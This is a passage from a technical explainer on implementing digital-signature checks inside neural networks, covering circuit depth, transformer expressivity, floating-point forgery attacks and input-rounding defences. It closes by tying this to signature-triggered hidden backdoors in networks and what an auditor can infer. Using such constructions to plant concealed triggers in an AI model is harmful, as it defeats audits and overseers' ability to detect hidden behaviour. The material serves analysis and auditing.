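| Two ReLUs for each test | 1 | 22 |
| Tests that share ReLUs | 1 | 11 |
| Tree of XORs, two ReLUs each | 4 | 20 |

The other step that needs gates, χ, depends on the sum u = 2a − b + c, and three neurons are enough:

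ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1) − ReLU(u − 2).

Corner functions would take four. The full permutation therefore has 14 neurons per bit per round, or 537,600 neurons in 48 layers, compared with 499,200 threshold gates. With corner functions it would have about 39 million neurons. Corner functions are best for small tables without a pattern, such as the S-box, while tests on a sum are better for functions that mainly count.

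### Sigmoid neurons

Another common neuron uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A single sigmoid neuron can approximate a threshold gate if the builder multiplies its input by a large constant c:

Sigmoid(c(s − t + ½)).

The ½ puts the steepest part of the curve halfway between two whole numbers. With c = 20, the output is within 0.00005 of 0 or 1. These errors add up in the next layer, so c must be larger if the next gate has many inputs or large weights. The increase is slow, because the error shrinks exponentially as c grows. In the five-layer multiplier for 2,048-bit numbers, the weights into one gate add up to about 4 million, and c = 70 is enough.

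Sigmoid networks can therefore compute everything that threshold circuits can, with the same number of layers and neurons. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag proved in *On the computational power of sigmoid versus boolean threshold circuits* (1991) that the reverse also holds at every constant depth, as long as the size and the weights are at most polynomial in n. They replace each sigmoid with a staircase of threshold gates whose steps are too small to change the final answer.

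The staircases can be very large. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) puts the number of gates at roughly (size × largest weight)^depth, where all three values are those of the network. For 1,000 neurons, weights up to 10 and three layers, that is about 10¹² gates. The proof also requires a clear margin between the outputs for accepted and rejected inputs. Nobody knows whether polynomial-size circuits of any depth can match a sigmoid network with weights of any size and an arbitrarily small margin.

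As a result, two layers of sigmoid neurons with small weights and a clear margin, like two layers of threshold gates, need more than polynomially many units to compute the parity of a bitwise AND. They therefore also need more than polynomially many to multiply integers, which signature checks require.

### Passing on whole sums

The November paper also shows that sigmoid networks can need fewer wires than threshold circuits. A threshold gate outputs only one bit, so every gate that tests a sum needs a wire from each of the sum's inputs. A sigmoid neuron can output the sum itself in compressed form. In the paper's three-layer circuit for parity, one neuron takes all n inputs and outputs Sigmoid(s/n), where s is the number of 1s. Each neuron in the second layer takes only this value and tests it against one threshold. The number of wires grows in proportion to n, while in threshold circuits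 of any constant depth it must grow faster.

For 2,048 bits, this takes about 6,000 wires. The smallest two-layer threshold circuit described earlier has 1,024 tests that each read every bit, so it needs about 2.1 million wires. However, the values for neighbouring counts differ by only about 0.0001, and the usual 16-bit floating-point numbers are too coarse to separate them reliably, since they are about 0.0005 apart in this range.

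ReLUs can use the same trick without compression, since ReLU(s) equals s when s is not negative. In the multiplier, reducing the shifted copies to two numbers took 72 billion of the 95 billion wires. With one additional layer, a network can compute the running totals in each block once, so that each test reads a single total. That cuts the 72 billion wires to about 40 million. The totals stay below 2²⁴, so 32-bit numbers can hold them exactly.

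### One pass through a transformer

Current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector for each token's position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes each layer as having two parts. The attention part gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions. The feedforward part then applies one hidden layer of ReLUs to each position's vector separately.

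If one position's vector holds all the bits a circuit needs, the feedforward part of each transformer layer can compute one layer of threshold gates. The feedforward part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so earlier bits stay available without copying. Real models also rescale their vectors between layers, and the construction has to account for this.

A single pass, from the input to the next token, stays within TC0 under modest assumptions about precision. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assume that for n tokens each position's vector has about log n bits in total. A function of so few bits has a lookup table of polynomial size, which a three-layer circuit can implement. Only the sums over all n positions need more. If one such sum takes D layers, a transformer layer becomes 9 + 2D circuit layers:

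1. Compute how much attention each position pays to each other position (3 layers).
2. Add up these scores (D layers).
3. Divide each score by the total and multiply it by the vector it belongs to (3 layers).
4. Add up the results (D layers).
5. Apply the feedforward part (3 layers).

Turning the tokens into vectors takes another three layers. If D is 4, a transformer with 100 layers becomes a threshold circuit with 1,703. The depth doesn't grow with n, so the circuit is in TC0.

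Merrill and Sabharwal stress that this limit applies only when n is large enough. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, and a lookup table covering all its possible values would have 2^65,536 rows. So the theorem can't show that a given model is too small for a given signature check.

With a fixed number of bits for each number, a single pass is weaker still. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such transformers stay within AC0 if they round after every addition, because rounding eventually stops a running count from growing. For example, a 16-bit floating-point number that increases by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. These transformers cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. They could still check signatures that come with a full transcript, since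 that check is in AC0.

### Padding tokens

A transformer limited to TC0 may still be unable to run some TC0 circuits. With fixed-size vectors, the number of operations in one pass grows only with the square of the input length n, and a circuit may need more. Li and colleagues showed that transformers can run all TC0 circuits if the vector size can grow polynomially with n.

Another option is to append blank tokens to the input, which gives the network more positions to compute with in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that with polynomially many blank tokens, transformers can compute exactly the functions in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that this hardly depends on the type of attention or the size of the vectors, but does depend on precision. Fixed precision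 gives AC0, and precision that grows with log n gives TC0.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives a direct construction, with one blank token for each gate and one for each of the gate's inputs. The vector that marks a token's position also stores how the gate is wired. The gate's token uses attention to average the gate's inputs, then compares the average with the threshold.

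This would be an awkward way to build a signature check. The RSA circuit with exponent 3 and two multiplications has 150 million gates and many more wires, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's limit. Placing the gates of each layer side by side in the feedforward part would be more practical.

### Which checks fit in one pass

A check fits in one pass at every key and message length only if its number of layers stays constant.

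| Computation | Number of layers |
|---|---|
| RSA with exponent 3 or 65537, without the hash | Constant |
| Schnorr with a fixed key, without the hash | Constant |
| Lattice equations modulo q | Constant |
| DSA, without the hash | Constant if the signer supplies the inverse |
| Adding elliptic-curve points in pairs | Grows with the logarithm of the number of points |
| Keccak on one block | Constant |
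| SHAKE256 on long messages | Grows in proportion to message length |
| Any check with a full transcript | Two |

For any one fixed length, every check in the table fits in a network with enough layers.

Repeating layers gives a network more depth with the same weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on padding shows that a padded transformer can compute everything that threshold circuits of depth about log n can, by running a block of its layers about log n times. That depth would be enough to add elliptic-curve points in pairs. Repeating layers also suits Keccak, whose rounds differ only in which fixed bits they flip. If the network tracks the round number, one two-layer block with about 22,400 neurons can compute all 24 rounds.

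### Writing out intermediate results

A language model generates text one token at a time and reads its earlier tokens on each pass. The intermediate steps it writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can run any circuit of T gates by writing T intermediate tokens. At each step, attention fetches the two inputs of the next gate, the feedforward part computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a token. The circuit can have any depth because the model can read each gate's output on later passes.

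This is the computation transcript again, but the network computes the values instead of receiving them from the signer, so it doesn't have to check them.

A transformer that generates only about log n chain-of-thought tokens stays in TC0, because a circuit can try every possible sequence of tokens in parallel and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that with polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

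Writing one token per gate would be wasteful for a signature check if one pass can run a whole Keccak permutation, because the model then only needs to output the resulting state. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries 16 bits, so the 1,600-bit state takes 100 tokens. Each of the 100 passes repeats the permutation and outputs the next 16 bits. The nine permutations in a Falcon-512 check would take about 900 tokens, and hashing a one-million-byte message with SHAKE256 would take about 735,000. The model must always pick its most likely token, since a single wrong token would make the hash wrong.

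Running a network for several passes doesn't always let it solve more problems. Diffusion language models start from noise and improve all the tokens together over many passes. Liu proved that if such a model's network removes noise perfectly, a constant number of passes is enough, so the model can only solve problems in TC0.

### Why training does not find these circuits

Networks usually get their weights from training, which adjusts them to reduce errors on examples. Researchers have tried many times to train networks to compute AES from pairs of plaintexts and ciphertexts, but according to Shamir, this has always failed. The network can memorise the examples but can't encrypt anything new, because a good cipher destroys all simple patterns in the data. Hash functions scramble their input for similar reasons, so training would probably fail for them too.

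Training a network to verify signatures is also difficult because almost all random inputs are invalid, so a network that rejects everything classifies nearly all of them correctly. Adding valid signatures to the training data removes this shortcut, but the network would still have to learn the hash function and the arithmetic from accept and reject labels alone.

Theory also suggests that no training method can learn every shallow circuit. Kearns and Valiant based their result on RSA, which a quantum computer could break. Arunachalam and colleagues instead used lattice problems to prove that if learning with errors (LWE) is hard for quantum computers, no efficient quantum algorithm can learn all two-layer threshold circuits from examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution. If Ring-LWE, the most structured version of LWE, is also hard, then deeper constant-depth circuits are hard to learn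 even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner can request the output for any input.

Arunachalam and colleagues also ruled out quasi-polynomial quantum learners, but only by assuming that Ring-LWE has no quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm. The quantum algorithm for structured lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026 appears to weaken this result. The results that rule out polynomial-time learners don't need the quasi-polynomial assumption, and the one for two-layer circuits doesn't use structured lattices.

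Training can work when the examples show every step and each step is small. Li and colleagues trained transformers to square a number repeatedly modulo a prime below 1,000. The task was hard to learn from questions and answers alone, but a single layer was enough when the examples included all the intermediate squares. There are fewer than 170,000 such squarings, but modulo a 2,048-bit number there are far too many to learn one by one, so the network would have to learn the multiplication circuit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes that proving a transformer can represent a computation doesn't show that training will find it.

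A builder can still construct a signature check, because the algorithm and the verification key are public. A short program can compute every weight from the formulas above, and the builder can then compare each layer's output, bit by bit, with ordinary verification software.

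## Making the check reject inputs that are not bits

Proofs of unforgeability assume that messages and signatures are strings of bits, but a neural network can take other numbers as input. If an attacker can enter 0.5 or −7, the network may accept a "signature" that corresponds to no valid string of bits.

Rejecting inputs that are not bits matters only if the attacker controls the numbers that reach the network. If a trusted program converts every input to bits first, the network never receives anything else.

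### Forgeries made of fractions

The two-layer check of a full transcript is especially easy to fool with inputs that are not bits. It tests clauses such as "at least one of a, b and c is 1", and the neuron for this clause computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c). The result is 0 if the clause holds, but it is also 0 if two of the three values are ½.

An attacker can therefore enter ½ for every signature bit and work out the transcript gate by gate, setting each NAND gate's output to 1 if either input is 0, to 0 if both inputs are 1, and to ½ otherwise. Every clause passes. If both inputs to the last gate are ½, the attacker can change its output to 1, as the check requires, and every clause still passes. This takes no more work than running the check once, for any message and signature scheme.

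Lattice signatures have a similar weakness. The short integer solution problem is hard because the solution must consist of whole numbers. In the earlier example with q = 8 and B = [3 6 1 5; 5 4 2 7], the message (1, 1) has no valid signature. But the fractions (0, 9/11) give

6 × 9/11 + 5 × 9/11 = 9 and 4 × 9/11 + 7 × 9/11 = 9.

Both sums are 1 more than a multiple of 8, so a ReLU network accepts them. Larger keys don't prevent this. With 512 equations and 12,288 signature bits, an attacker can set every signature input to ½ and then solve the equations for small corrections, typically around 0.002.

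### Finding a hidden corner

Real-valued inputs can also reveal what a network contains. Suppose a network computes a corner function of n bits, which outputs 1 for only one string, and an attacker wants to find that string. With binary inputs, each output of 0 rules out only one string, so the attacker may need about 2ⁿ queries.

Shamir shows that n queries with real-valued inputs are enough to recover an n-bit string, so a 256-bit string takes 256 queries. The attacker starts at the centre of the cube, where every input is 0.5, and adds n to one input at a time. A positive output means that this bit of the string is 1, and an output of 0 means that it is 0. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), which checks for the string 101, the three queries give 2.5, 0 and 2.5.

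### Extracting an AES key

In a Eurocrypt 2026 paper, David Gerault, Anna Hambitzer, Eyal Ronen and Shamir used real-valued inputs to break a ReLU network for the cipher AES-128. The attacker can't see the key but can choose the network's inputs and read its outputs.

AES starts by combining each input bit x with a key bit k by XOR, which the network computes as ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x). The attacker moves x slightly above and below 0:

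| Key bit | XOR for x = 0.1 | XOR for x = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

If k is 0, both inputs give the same value, so the network's final outputs are the same. If k is 1, the values differ, and the final outputs usually do too, so the attacker can recover the key one bit at a time.

Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1, so that −0.1 becomes 0, means the attacker can move an input in only one direction, but the attacker can still exploit the S-box. If the network builds the S-box from corner functions that drop to 0 before they reach any neighbouring corner, small changes near a corner affect only the output bits that are 1 there, so they have no effect on an S-box output of all 0s.

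Only the S-box input 01010010 gives an output of all 0s. The attacker tries the 256 values of eight plaintext bits until small changes no longer affect the ciphertext. If this happens at 11110000, the key bits are 11110000 XOR 01010010, or 10100010. AES has 16 S-boxes in its first round, so the attack tests 16 × 256 = 4,096 pairs of inputs. The attack on the undefended network takes 512 pairs in the code that Shamir and his co-authors published. They report a success rate of 100%, and the conference's reviewers reproduced their results.

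With small modifications, the attack also works on AES networks with sigmoid neurons. Kwangjo Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports recovering the full key every time in tests with 1,000 random keys, including for AES-192 and AES-256. Kim and Lee (2026), however, write in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* that the known attacks reach only the first round key, which is the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. They recovered the other half in about 2³⁹ queries.

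### Rounding the inputs and masking the output

Rounding every input to 0 or 1 could avoid these attacks, but Shamir points out that no continuous function can round all real numbers this way, because it has to pass through the values between 0 and 1 somewhere. The Eurocrypt paper's repair confines those intermediate values to a known range of inputs and forces the network's output to 0 whenever an input falls in that range.

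The first step is a steep function that rounds most inputs:

STEP(x) = 3(ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)).

It is 0 up to ⅓ and 1 from ⅔ onwards. Between them is what Shamir calls the danger zone, where STEP returns a fraction. The second step is a mask, which adds up the following expression for all the inputs:

3(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔) + ReLU(x − 1)).

(Shamir's slides leave out the factor of 3, but each term would reach only ⅓ without it.) The expression is 1 throughout the danger zone, falls to 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and stays 0 beyond them. The mask is therefore at least 1 if any input is in the danger zone.

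Let V be the output of the original network when it runs on the rounded inputs. The protected network can then compute

ReLU(STEP(V) − mask).

The second use of STEP keeps V between 0 and 1. Otherwise, fractional inputs could make V so large that subtracting the mask would not bring it down to 0.

The table shows what happens to a valid signature when an attacker replaces one bit that should be 1.

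| Replacement | After STEP | Mask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a cipher, the proof shows that an attacker learns nothing more from real-valued inputs than from binary ones. If an input is in the danger zone, the output is 0. Otherwise, the output depends only on the mask, which the attacker can compute without the key, and on the cipher's result for the rounded bits.

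The repair adds three layers, one each for the inputs, the second STEP and subtracting the mask. STEP and the mask share neurons, so four per input are enough. For a 2,048-bit signature and a 256-bit digest, that is about 9,200 neurons, compared with 150 million gates for a simple RSA check with exponent 3. A two-layer transcript check is affected more, because its depth rises to five and every transcript bit needs protection too. For the AES network, Shamir and his co-authors measured a slowdown of 2.8% for one block and 0.3% for 10,000 blocks.

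### What the repair guarantees for signatures

A signature check contains no secret key, so a guarantee against leaking the key is irrelevant here. The danger is that an attacker finds real numbers other than bits that the network accepts. Shamir argues that, with the repair, any such forgery would yield an ordinary forgery.

If the protected network gives a positive output, no input is in the danger zone, because the mask would have made the output 0. STEP has therefore turned every input into a bit, and the original check has accepted those bits. An attacker who forged the inputs could round them to get a valid binary signature. If the binary scheme is unforgeable, nobody can find such inputs for a new message.

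The repair stops both forgeries described above. It rejects the signature made of ½s because that signature is in the danger zone. It rounds (0, 9/11) to (0, 1), which fails the check because both sums are then 11.

The message has to go through the same rounding. If the network rounds a message entry of 0.2 to 0 while another part of the system treats 0.2 and 0 as different, one signature could authorise two different messages. The simplest solution is to use the rounded bits throughout the system.

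### Where floating-point arithmetic breaks the proof

The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic rounds. In September 2026, Kim and Lee recovered the first round key of the protected AES-128 network in 128 queries, using an input value that the protection fails to turn into a bit. Such values exist in all four formats they tested, so a more precise format doesn't help.

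It is easy to find values that STEP handles wrongly. The gaps between floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow. Where neighbouring numbers are 1 apart, x − ⅓ rounds to x and x − ⅔ rounds to x − 1. STEP then returns 3 instead of 1:

| Format | Input x | Computed x − ⅓ | Computed x − ⅔ | STEP(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 200 | 200 | 199 | 3 |
| float16 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,499 | 3 |
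| float32 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,999,999 | 3 |
| float64 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ − 1 | 3 |

The mask does not help, because it is 0 for large inputs. In the small lattice example, an attacker could submit (0, 10,000,000) as a signature on (1, 1), and STEP would turn it into (0, 3). Both sums would then be 33, again 1 more than a multiple of 8. A network that uses ReLUs for the products and sine neurons for the equations would accept this signature.

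Kim and Lee block their attack with a clamp before the rounding step, which keeps every finite input between 0 and 1. One way to build such a clamp is

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

For x = 10,000,000, the inner ReLU is 0 and the result is exactly 1. The more obvious formula, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but it subtracts two large numbers, so in float32 it returns 0 for x = 100,000,000.

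Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found a similar problem with large numbers that should cancel. Murray studied a program that certifies that small changes to an image can't change how a network classifies it. The program assumes exact arithmetic, so adding a million to every neuron in one layer and subtracting the effect in the next left its certificates unchanged. But at least 24 of the 9,549 images certified for the altered network had a close neighbour that the network classified differently when run in float32.

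Small errors also matter, because threshold gates built from two ReLUs don't correct them. No binary format can represent ⅓ exactly, and in float32 STEP(1) comes out as 0.99999994. One round of the Keccak circuit can multiply an error by up to 44, so in the worst case this error would exceed 1 after five rounds. The builder can avoid it by using ¼ and ¾ instead of ⅓ and ⅔, with a factor of 2 in STEP and 4 in the mask. Binary formats represent these constants exactly, and STEP(0) and STEP(1) are then exact too.

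Kim and Lee leave open whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure in finite precision. Part of the problem is simpler for signature checks because threshold circuits use whole-number weights, so once all inputs are exactly 0 or 1, float32 arithmetic is exact as long as the sums stay within 2²⁴. A proof would still have to cover the clamp, the rounding and the mask for every possible input.

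Exact protection is possible in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that floating-point networks can exactly match any function on floating-point inputs from −1 to 1, after its values are rounded to the format. Continuity doesn't prevent this, because a floating-point format has no numbers between two neighbours. Some network therefore accepts every valid string of bits and rejects all other inputs in this range.

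### What to test

Without a proof for the finished network, the builder has to test it. The attacks suggest four kinds of test:

- Exact bits. The layer-by-layer comparison with ordinary verification software should include both valid signatures and copies with one bit flipped. The values should match exactly, since later layers can magnify a small difference.
- Values near the rounding boundary. Replace one bit of a valid signature, and then many bits, with ½, with the two edges of the danger zone, and with the nearest representable numbers on either side. Inside the zone the output should be 0. Outside it, the output should be positive only if the rounded bits form a valid signature.
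- Extreme values. Try positive and negative numbers on both sides of every power of 2, where the gaps between numbers change, up to the largest number in the format. Infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) need separate tests, because Kim and Lee's clamp covers only finite inputs.
- Every number format in which the network will run. Bfloat16, for example, can represent all whole numbers only up to 256, so many of the sums in a signature check don't fit.

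The builder should also test how the rest of the system reads the output. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects outputs below ½ would let NaN through. A rule that accepts only outputs of at least ½ would reject NaN, as well as tiny positive outputs caused by rounding errors in the mask.

The tests have to use the same software and hardware as the finished system. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the order of additions affects the result, so different optimisations can give different outputs. In float32, for example, (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 gives 2²⁴, but 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) gives 2²⁴ + 2. Common file formats for exchanging networks don't record enough detail to determine the order.

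Even a thorough search can miss failures. Murray found no false certificates for normally trained networks when searching ordinary images at the standard distance. A search over all float32 inputs found false certificates in every network, though only for changes of about two millionths or less.

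## Which networks are large and deep enough

A network can fit a signature check if it has enough layers, enough neurons in each layer and an input large enough for the signature. The table gives the totals, including the hash, for checking a signature on a 256-bit message. Estimates are marked with ≈.

| Check | Layers | Gates | Input bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 256 |
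| RSA-2048, e = 3 | 48 + 2 = 50 | 30 + 0.5 ≈ 31 million | 2,048 + 256 = 2,304 |
| RSA-2048, e = 65537 | 48 + 2 = 50 | 500 + 0.5 ≈ 500 million | 2,304 |
| Falcon-512 | 432 + 6 = 438 | 4.5 + 14 ≈ 19 million | 6,464 + 256 = 6,720 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 384 + 3 + 40 ≈ 430 | 4.5 + 10 ≈ 15 million | ≈ 20,000 |
| Unstructured lattice scheme | 3 | ≈ 1.6 billion | 12,288 + 256 = 12,544 |
| Lamport with SHA3-256 | 48 + 2 = 50 | 256 × 0.5 ≈ 128 million | 65,536 + 256 = 65,792 |
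| RSA-2048, e = 65537, with intermediate values | 4 | 40 + 0.5 ≈ 41 million | 108,032 + 256 = 108,288 |
| Falcon-512 with a full transcript | 2 | 2 × 18.5 ≈ 37 million | ≈ 19 million |

In the first two RSA rows, the hash runs in parallel with the arithmetic and needs more layers, so it determines the depth. These rows assume SHA3-256. With the more common SHA-256, they would need at least 129 layers. The 40 layers in the ML-DSA row are for the swaps that place the nonzero coefficients of c, at about one layer each.

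Falcon's designers rate Falcon-512 as roughly as secure as RSA-2048 against attackers without a quantum computer. The signer compresses a standard Falcon-512 signature to 666 bytes, or 5,328 bits. The circuit in the table takes each coefficient as a 12-bit number, which adds about 1,100 bits but avoids the layers needed to decompress the signature. *New Efficient, Constant-Time Implementations of Falcon* (Pornin, 2019) gives a range of only about ±1,080 for the coefficients, so 12 bits are enough.

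These circuits are designed to have few layers rather than few gates, and a deeper circuit can be much smaller. For example, reducing a sum below 56 modulo 7 takes seven tests in one layer, for 7, 14, 21 and so on, but only three tests if they are spread over three layers. If the sum is 45, the first layer finds that it is at least 28 and subtracts 28, leaving 17. The second layer subtracts 14, leaving 3, and the third tests for 7 and subtracts nothing. In ML-DSA-44, this method replaces up to 9.7 million gates in one layer with about 14,000 gates in 14 layers.

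### One gate is too few

A single threshold gate cannot check signatures securely. An attacker can set each signature bit to 1 if its weight is positive and 0 otherwise, which gives a sum at least as large as a real signature's, so the gate accepts the forgery. For example, if the signature bits have weights +3, −2 and +1, the forged signature is 101. This choice doesn't depend on the message, so the gate accepts the same string as a signature on every message. The attacker doesn't need access to the network, because anyone can compute the weights from the verification key.

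A password does fit into one gate, because only one string has to reach the threshold.

More layers don't help if each signature bit can push the output in only one direction. This happens, for example, when each signature bit has weights of a single sign in the first layer and all later weights are positive. An attacker can then set every bit to the value that favors acceptance, however deep the network is. In a secure check, the direction in which one bit pushes the output has to depend on the other bits, as it does in a parity.

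### A narrow first layer is too few as well

The argument extends to networks with a few gates in the first layer, if the later layers read only those gates. Suppose the signature has 2,048 bits, the first layer has s gates, and each first-layer weight is 1, 0 or −1. The signature's contribution to each gate's sum then has at most 2,049 possible values, so there are at most 2,049^s combinations of contributions across the s gates.

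An attacker can go through the signature bits one at a time, keeping a list of the combinations of first-layer gate sums reached so far and one choice of bits that produces each. The attacker then runs the later layers on every combination in the final list and picks one that the network accepts. With ten gates, this takes about 2¹²¹ steps. A scheme with 128 bits of security therefore needs more than ten such gates in the first layer, and adding later layers cannot make up for having fewer. With weights up to 1,000, the same calculation shows that five gates are too few.

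No one can prove much about how many gates are needed, between ten and the tens of millions in the table. Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams showed in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) that some explicit functions need more gates in two layers than any fixed multiple of the input length, but their result is not about signatures. Even for finding a short pattern in a text, *String Matching* (2017) does not prove that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the text's length, although the two-layer circuit it describes does grow that way.

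Two layers are nevertheless enough for a secure check, as the last row of the table shows. The minimum depth is therefore exactly two.

### Four real networks

The next table gives the sizes of four networks. For the language models, we count only the feedforward neurons and assume that the input may contain any sequence of tokens.

| Network | Layers in sequence | Neurons per layer | Input bits |
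|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier with one hidden layer | 2 | 1,000 | 6,272 |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 | 64 to 2,048 filters | 1.2 million |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 blocks | 5,120 per token | 16,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 blocks | 14,336 per token | 2.2 million |

**The digit classifier** has enough layers for a check with a full transcript, but it would need about 37,000 times as many neurons and 3,000 times as many input bits. Its input could hold an RSA signature, but no known two-layer circuit close to this size can check one.

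**ResNet-50** has as many layers as the RSA check, which leaves none for reading bits out of pixel values, rejecting inputs that are not bits, or classifying the image. Its convolution layers produce about 11 million values for each image, fewer than the gates in any signature check in the table. These values are also much less flexible than gates, because the network computes them with about 23,000 filters and applies each filter with the same weights at every position in the image.

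**GPT-2 Large** takes up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. At about 15.6 bits per token, its input can hold about 16,000 bits, which is enough for RSA, Falcon-512 and the unstructured lattice scheme, but not for ML-DSA-44, Lamport signatures or either of the last two rows.

A transformer's depth is harder to judge than its size. A transformer block can compute at least one layer of threshold gates, and *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* uses this in its proof to simulate a circuit one layer at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal's conversion turns a block into 17 circuit layers if each long sum takes four layers. Together, these give a range of 36 to 615 layers for GPT-2 Large and 32 to 547 for Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit depths needed to verify RSA, Falcon and ML-DSA signatures all fall inside both ranges. The upper ends are far too high,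 since most of those layers are enormous lookup tables that a real block could not reproduce.

The hash gives a more concrete comparison. The two-layer version of a Keccak round needs 17,600 neurons in its first layer, more than a block of either model has for one token. A builder can make the round narrower by computing the parity of each column once and reusing it:

1. Compute the parities of the 320 columns, with 1,600 ReLUs.
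2. Combine each bit with two of these parities, with 4,800 ReLUs.
3. Apply χ, with another 4,800.

This fits within GPT-2 Large's 5,120 neurons, but 24 rounds now take 72 layers, twice the model's 36 blocks. The Keccak state has 1,600 bits and the model's vectors have 1,280 entries, so some bits would have to share entries or the state would have to be spread over several tokens.

Llama 3.1 8B can read 131,072 tokens of about 17 bits each, so only the full transcript is too long for it. Its 32 blocks are also enough to compute the hash if the state is spread over many tokens. If each of 1,600 tokens holds one bit of the state, attention can collect the bits needed at each position, and each block can compute a whole round with the single-layer method. The 24 rounds then take 24 blocks. GPT-2 Large cannot use this one-bit-per-token layout because its input is limited to 1,024 tokens.

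These comparisons treat the models' neurons as ReLUs. Both models use smoother functions that approximate a ReLU when the weights are large, so a real construction would also have to control the approximation error.

A network's weight count is a poor guide to whether a signature check fits in it. Falcon's circuit has 160 billion wires after the hash, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights. But a network can need far fewer connections than the circuit, because its neurons can pass on whole sums and threshold gates cannot. In Falcon's reduction modulo q, up to 1.6 million tests each read about 17,000 bits, which takes 28 billion wires. A network that computes each of the 512 sums once and passes it on needs one more layer but only about 10 million wires. Language models also have far fewer neurons than weights. GPT-2 Large has 774 million weights but only 184,320 feedforward neurons,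 which every token shares.

### How long a cryptographic network takes to run

Nobody appears to have published timings for a signature check built as a network. The nearest measurements come from the AES network by Shamir and his co-authors, whose published code includes a comparison with language models. The code's description does not specify the hardware.

| Test | Protected AES network | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.1 8B |
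|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AES blocks | 11 ms | 539 ms | Not measured |
| 2,048 tokens, or about 512 AES blocks | 6.18 ms | 30.1 ms | 1.79 s |

In the first test, AES adds 2% to the running time of GPT-2 Large. In the second, it would add about 20% to GPT-2 Large and 0.3% to Llama. The percentages differ because the AES network takes more than half as long for 512 blocks as for 10,000. Most of the time for a small job is therefore spent running the layers in sequence, regardless of the amount of data. Similarly, in a separate benchmark, the unprotected network took 0.35 ms for one block and 3.5 ms for 10,000.

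AES-128 uses 160 S-boxes per block. At 1,024 neurons each, they need about 164,000 neurons, roughly a third as many as one Keccak permutation. A Falcon-512 check needs as many neurons as 100 to 230 AES blocks. It would probably take longer than running the AES network on that many blocks, because its 438 layers have to run in sequence. An RSA check has far fewer layers, but its middle layers are much wider than any layer in the AES network.

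The timings also predate the clamp that Kim and Lee proposed in September 2026 to stop their floating-point attack. The clamp adds two ReLUs per input, so it should add little to the running time.

### Why limits on depth exclude little

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) starts from the theorem that places a single transformer pass in TC0. Every check in the table has constant depth for messages of a fixed length, so the theorem does not rule any of them out.

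The table also doesn't show the smallest possible depth. Siu and Roychowdhury proved that three layers of small-weight gates are enough to raise an integer to a power or to divide, and that four are enough to multiply many integers together.

RSA with exponent 3 can even do without a separate division. Parekh and colleagues compute the product of three m-bit numbers as a weighted sum of m³ gates, all in one layer. When the three numbers are the same 2,048-bit signature, about 1.4 billion of these products are distinct. The rest of the check works like the lattice equations:

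1. The builder replaces the weight of each product by its remainder modulo N, so the sum S is less than about 1.4 billion times N.
2. The signature is valid if S equals h, h + N, h + 2N or another value in this series, where h is the padded digest. Testing for all of them takes about 2.9 billion gates.
3. An output gate reports whether any of the values matched.

Without the hash, this check has three layers and about 4.3 billion gates, compared with 19 layers and 30 million gates in the smaller design. Its weights have up to 617 decimal digits, so no ordinary number format can hold them. The design is useless in practice, but it shows that limits on size and precision, rather than depth, keep a shallow network from containing an RSA check.

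Signers can also reduce the depth by sending intermediate values, as in the last two rows of the table. A language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so the number of layers in one pass does not limit what it can compute over a long answer.

### What an auditor can infer

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a neural network can have hidden behaviour that is triggered by a valid digital signature. An auditor may therefore want to know whether a particular network could contain a signature check.

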